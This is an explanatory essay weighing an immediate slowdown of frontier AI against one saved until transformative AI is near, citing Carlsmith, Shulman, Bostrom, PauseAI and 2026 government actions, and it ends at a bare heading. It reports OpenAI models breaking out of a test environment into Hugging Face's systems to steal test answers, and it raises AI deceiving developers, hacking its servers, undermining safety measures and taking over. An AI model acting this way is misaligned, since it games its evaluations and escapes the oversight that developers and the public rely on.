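# Whether to slow frontier AI now or wait for clear signs that transformative AI is near

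## The choice between slowing AI now and slowing it later

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make these models. Many people who study the field, and some who run the companies, think development should slow down at some point so that safety research can keep up, but they disagree about when. Some want restrictions now. Others would wait until shortly before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A third group wants governments and companies to prepare now and act once AI reaches a threshold set in advance.

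Many people oppose slowing AI at all, whether now or later. Semafor reported in July 2026 that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) will inevitably destroy humanity. Some people who fear a catastrophe also oppose a slowdown. The researcher Katja Grace collected their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022): careful countries and companies would fall behind reckless ones, worldwide coordination looks hopeless, regulators cannot understand a technology that does not exist yet, and a delay would only postpone the disaster by a few years.

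Even if everyone cooperated, slowing AI would also delay its benefits, since safe and very capable AI might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates this tradeoff in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay would need to lower the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The choice between slowing now and slowing later matters little to anyone who doubts that a delay would reduce risk that much. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a delay of some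 years would easily meet this threshold, though maybe not a delay of decades.

### Compute and algorithms

Developers make frontier models more capable mainly by using more computing power and finding better methods. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Algorithmic progress covers improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The two gains multiply. If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, the result is roughly what it would have achieved with thirty times the compute and the old methods. Researchers call this product effective compute.

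Regulators focus on compute because they can find and count the chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which sit in data centres, use a lot of electricity and come from a supply chain with few suppliers. A better training method is harder to track because it may be a page of code, or an idea that an engineer takes to a new employer. Carlsmith therefore sees compute as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI, and gives the difficulty of verifiably restricting algorithmic research as one reason why restraint might not hold for decades.

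Governments have already written compute thresholds into AI rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working example, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it after entering office. The European Union adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Developers who exceed such a threshold have to report, test or document more, but they may still train. A compute cap goes further by limiting training compute itself, through law or agreement, either for each training run or for the total hardware used in development. It leaves algorithmic progress free to continue.

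### What counts as slowing down

A slowdown reduces the speed of frontier development, and a pause stops it for a time. Pacing is the 2026 term for deliberately controlling that speed. People who favour one of these may oppose another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress but stressed that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described stopping or pausing AI as both infeasible and undesirable. Grace's definition is much wider than either and includes a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from riskier to safer projects, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe.

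A pause needs rules about what companies may not do while it lasts. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal that borrows from the old nuclear deal with Iran, describes two ways to freeze development at the existing frontier. One would hold every company at the level it has reached, which would preserve the leader's advantage. The other would end that advantage by letting the other companies catch up with the leader, but no company could go further.

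*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing AI so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and continue until somebody develops superintelligence. Although a slowdown requires choosing a rate, its appeal is that nobody has to pick the right moment to begin or end it. Starting as soon as possible is still a choice to slow AI now rather than later.

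The case for waiting rests on the idea of crunch time, the last stretch before transformative AI, when decisions about it matter most. People who use the term expect models to be stronger by then, and so able to do more of the safety research themselves. They also expect researchers to know better what dangerous systems look like, and governments to be paying attention. A developer will be able to spend extra time and money making a particular system safe, which nobody can do for a system that is years away. The expected drawbacks are that more people will be competing for influence, more money will be at stake, and events may move faster than institutions can follow.

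The choice depends a lot on whether the people involved will realise that transformative AI is near. In 2023, some people expected to recognise crunch time about a year ahead, by seeing nearly dangerous abilities in existing models. Others replied that crunch time had already begun.

### Slow now, commit now, or decide later

In this debate, "later" can mean that governments or companies should bind themselves now to a slowdown that starts at a specified point, or that they should leave the decision open. People often confuse these two positions with each other and with support for immediate restrictions.

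Slowing now means that restrictions take effect whether or not transformative AI looks close. Its supporters do not need to determine when transformative AI is near, but they must accept the drawbacks of restraint while the danger is still disputed.

Committing now to slow AI later requires a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that starts the slowdown when it is met. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a detailed version for AI companies. Each developer tests its frontier models for dangerous capabilities. No developer has to pause until a model fails. The developer of that model then pauses certain research and development, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only after they have analysed the capability, put precautions in place and reached certain safety thresholds.

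Someone does have to decide whether the condition has been met, and this can go badly. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if its systems reach the "critical" tier of its own safety policy. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside safety experts believed the episode may have crossed the critical threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed.

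Deciding later leaves open both the date of a slowdown and the condition that would trigger it, but people can still prepare in the meantime. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", so that societies are able to restrain AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. The employees in Nolan's headline asked Washington to help develop the tools for a slowdown, without asking any company to slow down yet. People who decide later can use everything they have learned by then, but they may also find a good commercial reason not to slow down.

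### One company, one country, all leading countries

How long restraint can last depends on who takes part, and this affects the best time to use it.

A single company can slow down without losing its place only if it is ahead of its closest rival. Carlsmith calls using up this advantage "burning a lead". A company with a three-month lead has about three months to use, and if it uses them this year, it will not have them next year unless it pulls ahead again. It can also drop out of the race and fall behind, but the remaining companies would still create the risk. Companies do sometimes stop briefly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone for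 the sake of long-term safety, since less cautious rivals would gain ground.

National law removes part of this problem because it can bind every company in the country at once. How long a country can slow down then depends on its lead over other countries. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American lead over China in raw capabilities is about four to eight months. It nevertheless estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers get much of their progress from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). So a law in the United States alone might allow a slowdown of about a year. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and a different estimate of the lead would change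 how long the slowdown could last. The group also thinks Washington could impose such a slowdown today with very little preparation, so set-up time is a weak reason to start a slowdown of this scale early.

The time needed to arrange a slowdown is a much stronger reason not to wait when all the leading countries have to take part. At least one more government must agree, the parties must choose auditors they all trust, and each will want proof that the others are complying. An international slowdown also provides far more time. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years and potentially decades. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A long agreement also creates a danger of compute overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody is using for training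 but that developers could quickly put to use if the agreement collapsed.

Whether a country gains by holding back also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In an example with invented figures, Carlsmith supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country does better by rushing too. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country has a strong reason to hold back as well. Slowing down at a given date can therefore make sense as part of an agreement even if it would be foolish for a country to do it alone.

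Two people can seem to disagree about timing when they are thinking of different participants. A careful company acting alone with a few months to spare has an obvious reason to save them for later, but anyone who wants a treaty in force when transformative AI is near has to start well before then. Holden Karnofsky distinguished these cases in *We're not ready*, where he wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, but that he was less certain whether a partial pause would be good.

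### The question from 2022 to 2026

Grace's essay appeared in December 2022, when few people worried about extinction from AI were openly discussing a slowdown. Grace noted that some of them were already planning how to coordinate one later, for example when a dangerous system was ready for deployment, but she found no consideration of working to slow AI immediately. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute for new models. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now." More than 30,000 people signed the letter,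 but The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that it had not secured a pause.

The question came up again in the summer of 2026, when AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the industry. Axios reported Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, and the employees' letter came out the same month. In September Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that slowing down had since become necessary. Dave Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and he questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

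People who agree that AI should slow down still disagree about when, even within one small research group. In August 2026, everyone on the AI Futures Project team was confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onwards. They define this milestone as the point at which companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI, and their median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2027 to 2030. They all wanted to pilot moderate pacing immediately, but they disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought doing so was clearly good in expectation, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good.

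## The case for slowing down now

The case for stopping AI development as soon as possible rests mostly on how hard it would be to stop, and it doesn't require believing that today's models are about to kill anyone. Nobody knows how far off dangerous systems are. Governments would need a long time to agree on a pause, and companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. Each year of waiting also gives those who want to continue more money and influence. Since the world will probably misjudge when dangerous systems will arrive, supporters of this view would rather stop some years early than slightly late. Some of them add that the newest models may already be somewhat dangerous, and that by the time everybody is confident of this, it will be late to begin a pause.

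*Stop AI Now*, an essay by a former student of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, compares AI development to a runaway train heading towards a cliff that nobody can see. Waiting until the last moment to brake works only if people know where the edge is, brake before they reach it, and keep anyone from disabling the brakes until then. The essay's author is not optimistic about any of these conditions. Even if each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about one in three, assuming they were independent. They probably aren't, since people who can see the edge are more likely to brake, so the real odds would be somewhat better.

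Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, builds on Katja Grace's short case for an early pause. Dickens compares pausing as soon as possible with pausing at human-level AI, defined as AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled humans or better. People who prefer the later pause say that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens mainly asks which pause would be easier to achieve and spends little time on whether these claims are right.

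### Stopping takes time

*Stop AI Now* lists what has to happen once people decide to stop: the US government opens talks with China and perhaps a few other key countries, those countries agree on how to stop, and the rest of the world joins them. The list leaves out other steps. Before the US government decides anything, enough voters and legislators have to want a pause, and somebody has to work out how inspectors would track the chips. After signing, countries have to ratify the agreement, and many agreements give the parties time to adjust before the obligations begin.

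PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a campaign group's answer to its critics, warns that the whole process could take many years. Two older treaties suggest roughly how long. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, about two years after formal talks began in December 1986. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, and a partial ban took effect five years later, in October 1963. If the US government needs another six months to two years to decide, a treaty on AI might take between two and a half and seven years. A process that began in December 2026 would then end between the middle of 2029 and the end of 2033. The AI Futures Project team's median estimates for the Automated Coder run from 2027 to 2030, so even a treaty begun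 today might well come too late.

Political will can greatly shorten treaty negotiations. In July 1963, once the leaders wanted a deal, negotiators settled the text of the nuclear test ban in under two weeks, partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty written in a hurry would probably leave out algorithmic research because it is also hard to verify.

The time needed to build political support and negotiate policies is a good reason to begin that work now. It is a weaker reason to restrict training now, because a government can negotiate while its companies keep training models. Dickens concedes in a footnote that AI may already have reached human level by the time the support and policies exist. The strongest argument for using this delay to justify immediate restrictions is that negotiators who need five years are much better off if AI advances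 slowly during those years. PauseAI similarly says that an early pause would give the world breathing room.

A long delay in responding also means that governments should draw the line earlier. The old nuclear deal with Iran, on which *AI breakout time* bases its proposal, aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb. If the world needs five years to respond to AI, a similar margin would put the line five years before the danger begins. Anyone who thinks the danger begins with the Automated Coder and accepts the team's medians would have had to draw that line between 2022 and 2025.

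### What Washington did in June 2026

Critics reply that a frightened government would not wait for a treaty. It could order the few leading American companies to stop within days and settle the details afterwards.

New legislation would take longer. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules, about eight months after Enron collapsed. The commenter gives 15 months for the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis, but it passed 22 months after Lehman Brothers fell in September 2008. An agency then needs money, staff and another 12 to 24 months to write the rules. The commenter estimates a total of four to six years before the rules can be enforced. But a government can also use its existing powers or ask for voluntary cooperation, and the Trump administration did both in June 2026.

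On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted model, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10:30 that night, when ABC News published the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

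The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. It announced the limited release on 26 June. General release followed on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). This made GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to clear a government access process, according to Stan's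 *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

The US government can evidently cut off users' access to a frontier model within hours. But both measures restricted only access, and the companies remained free to train. While Anthropic's two models were offline, OpenAI was preparing one that it and the administration considered "on par" with Mythos. A freeze on releases alone may do some harm, because outside researchers lose access to the newest systems while the companies keep improving them.

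An order to stop training would probably work about as fast, since only a few companies do the largest training runs. Altman has said that OpenAI had to pause its training after the Hugging Face break-in. The legal basis for such an order is less certain. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI from the White House, and CP24 found that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless."

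The government may also have acted on poor information. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, this method had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but a government that can act within an afternoon has little time to check whether action is justified.

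The argument from delay is therefore weak for a short emergency stop inside the United States, but much stronger for a stop that has to last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could pause alone for about a year. A treaty that takes two and a half years to arrange will not be ready by the end of that pause unless most of the work is done beforehand.

### Stopping gets harder as AI becomes more valuable

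The US government recalled Fable three days after its release, when few businesses could have come to depend on it and Anthropic's other models were still running. Supporters of an early pause doubt that later interventions would be so easy. Dickens expects human-level AI to be so profitable that companies will find it very hard to stop and their lobbyists will fight any attempt to make them. *Stop AI Now* adds that with each day of waiting, the companies get richer, society depends more on AI, and the world has more chips and data centres. According to PauseAI, waiting also persuades more people that a pause is impossible. Campaigners may eventually have to compete with large numbers of persuasive articles written by AI.

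Hospitals and software companies would probably resist a pause in developing new models less than a shutdown, because they could keep using the models they have. They would lose only future improvements, and people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new. Investors, however, have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models, so a pause would cost them money immediately, and their stake grows each year.

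Dickens also doubts that a company would judge the danger fairly. Continuing might contribute to a catastrophe, but pausing would certainly lose the company profits, and a competitor might cause the catastrophe anyway. Dickens thinks this pressure will push companies towards believing whatever lets them continue. In most cases, companies still make the decision themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Xinhua reported that OpenAI itself had judged the models to be below the "critical" level of its own safety policy in biology and cybersecurity. The problem is worst for a careful company that plans to use up its lead on a last-minute pause. Under a treaty or a law, the decision would no longer be the company's to make.

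Secret projects could also become harder to find as AI improves. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and Dickens expects it to be better at capabilities research. Progress in capabilities is easy to measure, and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models, for example, have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. If one person in a garage with a good model can do the work that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will have far more places to look.

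PauseAI also wants a pause now, but it is less worried about this. Large clusters of chips are hard to buy and hard to hide, so it thinks groups other than governments couldn't secretly gather enough computing power until at least a decade after the big companies first could. The two views conflict only if cheap AI researchers can also work with much less hardware. If they still need a large cluster, a person in a garage could use them to come up with ideas but not to test them.

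One strong argument for waiting, which Dickens raises, is that job losses could make a pause easier to win later. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, opposition could grow enough to outweigh the companies' money. Dickens hopes this is right but does not think it justifies waiting. Dickens defines human-level AI as able to do most jobs, so the largest job losses would come at about the same time as the danger or after it. People who have lost their jobs may also ask for something else, such as income support or a ban on replacing workers in their industry, and neither would limit the training of frontier models. Smaller job losses could still come early enough to build support for a pause. Voters and officials may also become more willing to act as they see what the models can do, even without job losses.

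### Being too early and being too late

PauseAI credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the rule that, when a deadline is uncertain, one should act as if the earliest possible deadline were the real one. A student who does not know whether an exam is on Monday or Friday should be ready by Monday. If the exam is on Friday, the student has lost a pleasant weekend, which is much better than failing.

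Taken literally, the rule of planning for the shortest deadline ignores how likely that deadline is. Following it in 2015 would have meant stopping AI research if people could imagine a breakthrough the following year. The rule is also a poor guide when the shortest deadline leaves no time to act. If dangerous AI arrives next week, no policy will stop it. The argument would be better if it included the probability of each deadline.

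| | Danger arrives before a later slowdown takes effect | Danger arrives after that |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down now** | Restrictions reduce the risk | Too early: the benefits of AI come late and nobody is safer (cost E) |
| **Slow down later** | Too late: the risk is higher than it had to be (cost L) | No loss |

Let p be the probability of the middle column. L includes only the harm that slowing down now would have prevented. Slowing down now is the better bet when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × E, that is, when p is larger than E / (E + L).

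Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is as bad as an added 0.1 to 1 percentage point of existential risk. If we take the upper figure and suppose that a year's slowdown now would lower the risk by 20 percentage points if the danger is near, then E is 1 and L is 20, both in percentage points of risk. Slowing down now then makes sense if p, the probability that the danger is near, is above about 5%. Many people who worry about AI would put p higher than that, so the argument easily succeeds on these assumptions.

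The slowdown is much harder to justify if it works poorly. If companies in other countries carry on, or algorithms keep improving, and the risk falls by only half a point, then L is 0.5 and p has to be above 67%. A longer pause also raises the required p. PauseAI wants an indefinite pause, lasting until there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. If the pause lasts ten unnecessary years, E is 10, and even a reduction of 20 points requires p to be above 33%. PauseAI acknowledges that a pause might turn AI into a permanent taboo, a concern it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. To prevent this, it proposes setting out in advance the conditions under which development would resume.

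Slowing down too early may also make it harder to slow down again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unnecessary pause now would use up the lead or the public's patience, leaving the world to suffer the full loss L when the danger arrived. With the original figures, the loss from slowing too early rises from 1 to 11, and p has to be above 35% for slowing now to be the better choice. People disagree about whether a first pause would make a second one harder or easier. If it made the second one easier, the loss from slowing too early would be smaller than in the table.

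The 2023 calls for a pause are a partial test. PauseAI's proposal would, among other limits, stop the development of general models expected to exceed GPT-4. Developers went far beyond GPT-4, and no catastrophe had followed by December 2026. On Carlsmith's figures, three years of unnecessary delay would have done as much harm as 0.3 to 3 points of risk. But a supporter of the pause could answer that the danger still lies ahead, and that safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare for it. The table's "nobody is safer" would then be wrong, and pausing early would have done less harm.

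### A pause with a date

Supporters of an immediate pause often compare it with a promise to pause at some unspecified later time. That comparison favours them, because such a promise relies on people recognising the right moment and then keeping their word. A pause with a fixed date, such as one agreed in January for the end of September, avoids much of this problem. Nobody has to recognise the danger when it comes, and governments have time to prepare inspections. A single company can also propose the date publicly and promise to keep to it if its rivals do, which gives everyone something definite to agree on.

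Even an immediate pause would need a start date. Companies cannot safely end every training run the moment an agreement is signed, and a promise to stop "as soon as possible" would let each of them delay. A pause that begins in two months is close to what supporters of an immediate pause are asking for.

A date several years away is much less attractive to them. Companies could borrow money, hire staff and buy chips to get as far as possible before the deadline. By then AI would be more valuable, and the pressure to postpone the pause would be greater. The danger might also arrive before the date does. Setting a date for a pause therefore avoids the objections about judgement and preparation however distant the date is, but it avoids those about money and deadlines only if the date is near.

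### What a pause would cover

People who call for a pause now often don't specify what would stop. A pause could mean a limit on the size of training runs, a halt to new data centres or a ban on all work that makes models more capable. It might also exempt intelligence agencies. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

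PauseAI's proposal is more specific than most. It would pause development of general models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or seem likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Regulators could approve particular training runs so that safety researchers could still learn from larger models. The group also wants to pause relevant improvements in algorithms but admits that this would be harder to enforce. It does not expect governments to adopt the plan as written. It also warns that a compromise could be worse than no pause, for example if one country stopped while a less careful one continued, or if an international agreement was not properly enforced.

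Karnofsky made a similar distinction in *We're not ready*, though with little confidence. He was hopeful about a moratorium that would send a strong signal to other countries. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel, had patchy enforcement and let hardware and algorithms keep improving. A pause that Washington imposed in a few days, on the model of June 2026, could easily have all these faults.

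## The case for saving a slowdown until transformative AI is close

A year's delay pushes back transformative AI by a year, whether the delay comes now or at the last moment. If companies and governments will tolerate only a limited amount of delay, they should use it when it reduces the risk most. People who favour waiting think this will be when transformative AI is close. They can accept that today's models pose some risk and still worry that a slowdown in 2026 would use up this tolerance on systems much weaker than the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

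### Why a month near the end might be worth more

Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI might change the world, argued for saving a slowdown until transformative AI is close in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can do the work of improving AI. Around the same time, AI could become powerful enough to take over or to undermine nuclear deterrence. He thinks having six months instead of two to make such systems safe could make a huge difference. The four extra months would triple the time available at that point, whereas adding them to a ten-year run-up would lengthen it by about 3%.

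Some safety work can only happen late. Researchers cannot test whether a system deceives its developers until the system exists, and what they learn from a weaker model may not carry over. Other work needs an early start, because it takes years to train a good researcher or set up a competent regulator, and a few months at the end would do little for either. How much more a month of slowdown is worth near the end than now therefore depends on what people would do with it.

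AI itself could do much of the safety research left until transformative AI is close. Some supporters of waiting guess that a pause would be about ten times as useful once AI can contribute seriously to that research. GPT-4 could not, and they doubt that pausing shortly after its release in 2023 would have done much good. This argument weakens as models improve. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, and Amodei no longer wants to wait. Anyone who opposed a pause in 2023 for this reason now has to say how much more help from AI is worth waiting for.

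Shulman also expects more political support later, when everyone can see what AI can do. He thinks a voluntary pause before then would weaken the people most worried about the risk, because the least worried companies would keep going and gain ground. He made a similar point about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a halt to training large models. Chip factories and data centres could have kept growing, so countries that ignored the pause would have gained on those that observed it. Shulman did not sign the letter, but he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

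Even if an early pause did some good, Shulman would rank it low among his requests to politicians, because he thinks the benefit would be small and it greatly annoys people who want AI to advance. He would rather ask for more research on preventing misaligned AI and for governments able to stop companies from cutting corners. He also liked President Biden's reporting rules, since they helped officials see danger coming without slowing AI much.

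Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. His objection is therefore mainly to a voluntary or one-sided pause, which also worries PauseAI. They disagree more about whether a binding agreement is worth pursuing now than about whether a partial pause is a good idea.

### Would AI speed up safety work enough?

The case for waiting is weaker if, as Dickens expects, AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Developers train models on large amounts of data or with quick, easily obtained feedback, such as whether a program runs. Little of either is available for questions about long-term strategy or what an AI's goals should be. A model could become excellent at programming and still be poor at judging whether a safety plan makes sense. It might even set safety research back if it became better at writing persuasive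 arguments than correct ones and researchers spent months on its mistakes.

But AI might also have an advantage in subjects like philosophy and strategy. They mostly require thought, and a company could run thousands of copies of a model that thinks well, whereas biologists have to wait for experiments however clever the AI is. Running more copies only helps if the model is good at the subject, since otherwise the copies would mostly produce more bad work.

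The value of waiting for AI labour also depends on the kind of slowdown. If a pause stops capabilities research, a company can put all its AI researchers on safety, so it doesn't matter that they would have been even better at capabilities research. If the slowdown only caps training compute, the company could have them develop better algorithms instead, which would weaken the cap. A plan that relies on AI labour for safety therefore needs a pause that covers more than training compute.

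Developers may also be unable to trust the AI they ask to help find its own faults. Shulman describes the late period as one in which AI might hack the servers it runs on and undermine its developers' safety measures. But he notes that checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model might be able to catch a stronger one in a lie by cross-examining it. He suggested this for countries that have to judge a rival's more advanced AI, but developers could try it on safety research. It would probably work better for a piece of code than for a theory about how future systems will behave.

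### What delay costs people now alive

Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, has published an argument for reaching advanced AI quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive, and leaves future generations for later work.

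About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The idea that this view favours speed already appeared in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, which listed it among the book's points.

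His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom said he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable, because the model leaves out a great deal.

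The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Launching today would carry a risk p₀ of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by a fraction g each year. After t years the risk is

p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

The expected years of life remaining, if the launch happens at time t, are

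E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at

t = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Then r is 0.105, the number inside the logarithm is 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. In the first year, research lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, a gain of five points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but only half of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it no longer exceeds the loss once the risk reaches about 19%.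 With progress of 10% a year, this threshold is the same for any higher starting risk.

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each added to the previous ones. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and all assume that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Risk of launching today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
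| Future years count 3% less per year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years also matter less to people who already have many | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait, because people who care less about the distant future gain less from living for centuries. In the formula, m₀ + r becomes m₀ + ρ + r, where ρ is the discount rate.

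A better life after the launch shortens the wait. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after, and write B for m₀ + ρ, A for q₀/B and C for q₁/(m₁ + ρ). It is then best to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

B(C − A) / (C(B + r))

This comes to about 25% in the table's third row. The limit never rises above B/(B + r), which is about 34% here, no matter how good life after the launch might be. So if the risk is 50% and research is still cutting it by 10% a year, no benefit is large enough to justify launching immediately.

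For the last row, Bostrom uses a standard formula for risk aversion. He values a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ set at 0.26. Doubling those years therefore less than doubles the value, which makes people less willing to gamble the life they have.

Even on Bostrom's premise, then, someone who puts the risk at 50% should be willing to wait for years. This result depends greatly on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once even at a 50% risk, since people would keep dying while the launch became hardly any safer. Pessimism about safety research can therefore be a reason to launch sooner, although it is usually a reason to want a pause.

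Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. At a rate of 1/40, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The average person can have 40 years left without a fortieth of the population dying each year, because most deaths come in old age. Using 0.78% in the basic model lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6%. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

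The harm from a delay also depends on when it happens. A pause now would hold up any medical advances AI might bring before superintelligence arrives, whereas a late pause would let people benefit from them in the meantime. When readers suggested that longevity research could save lives without superintelligence, Bostrom agreed that success there would justify a longer wait. He added that AI might help that research succeed, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

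### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

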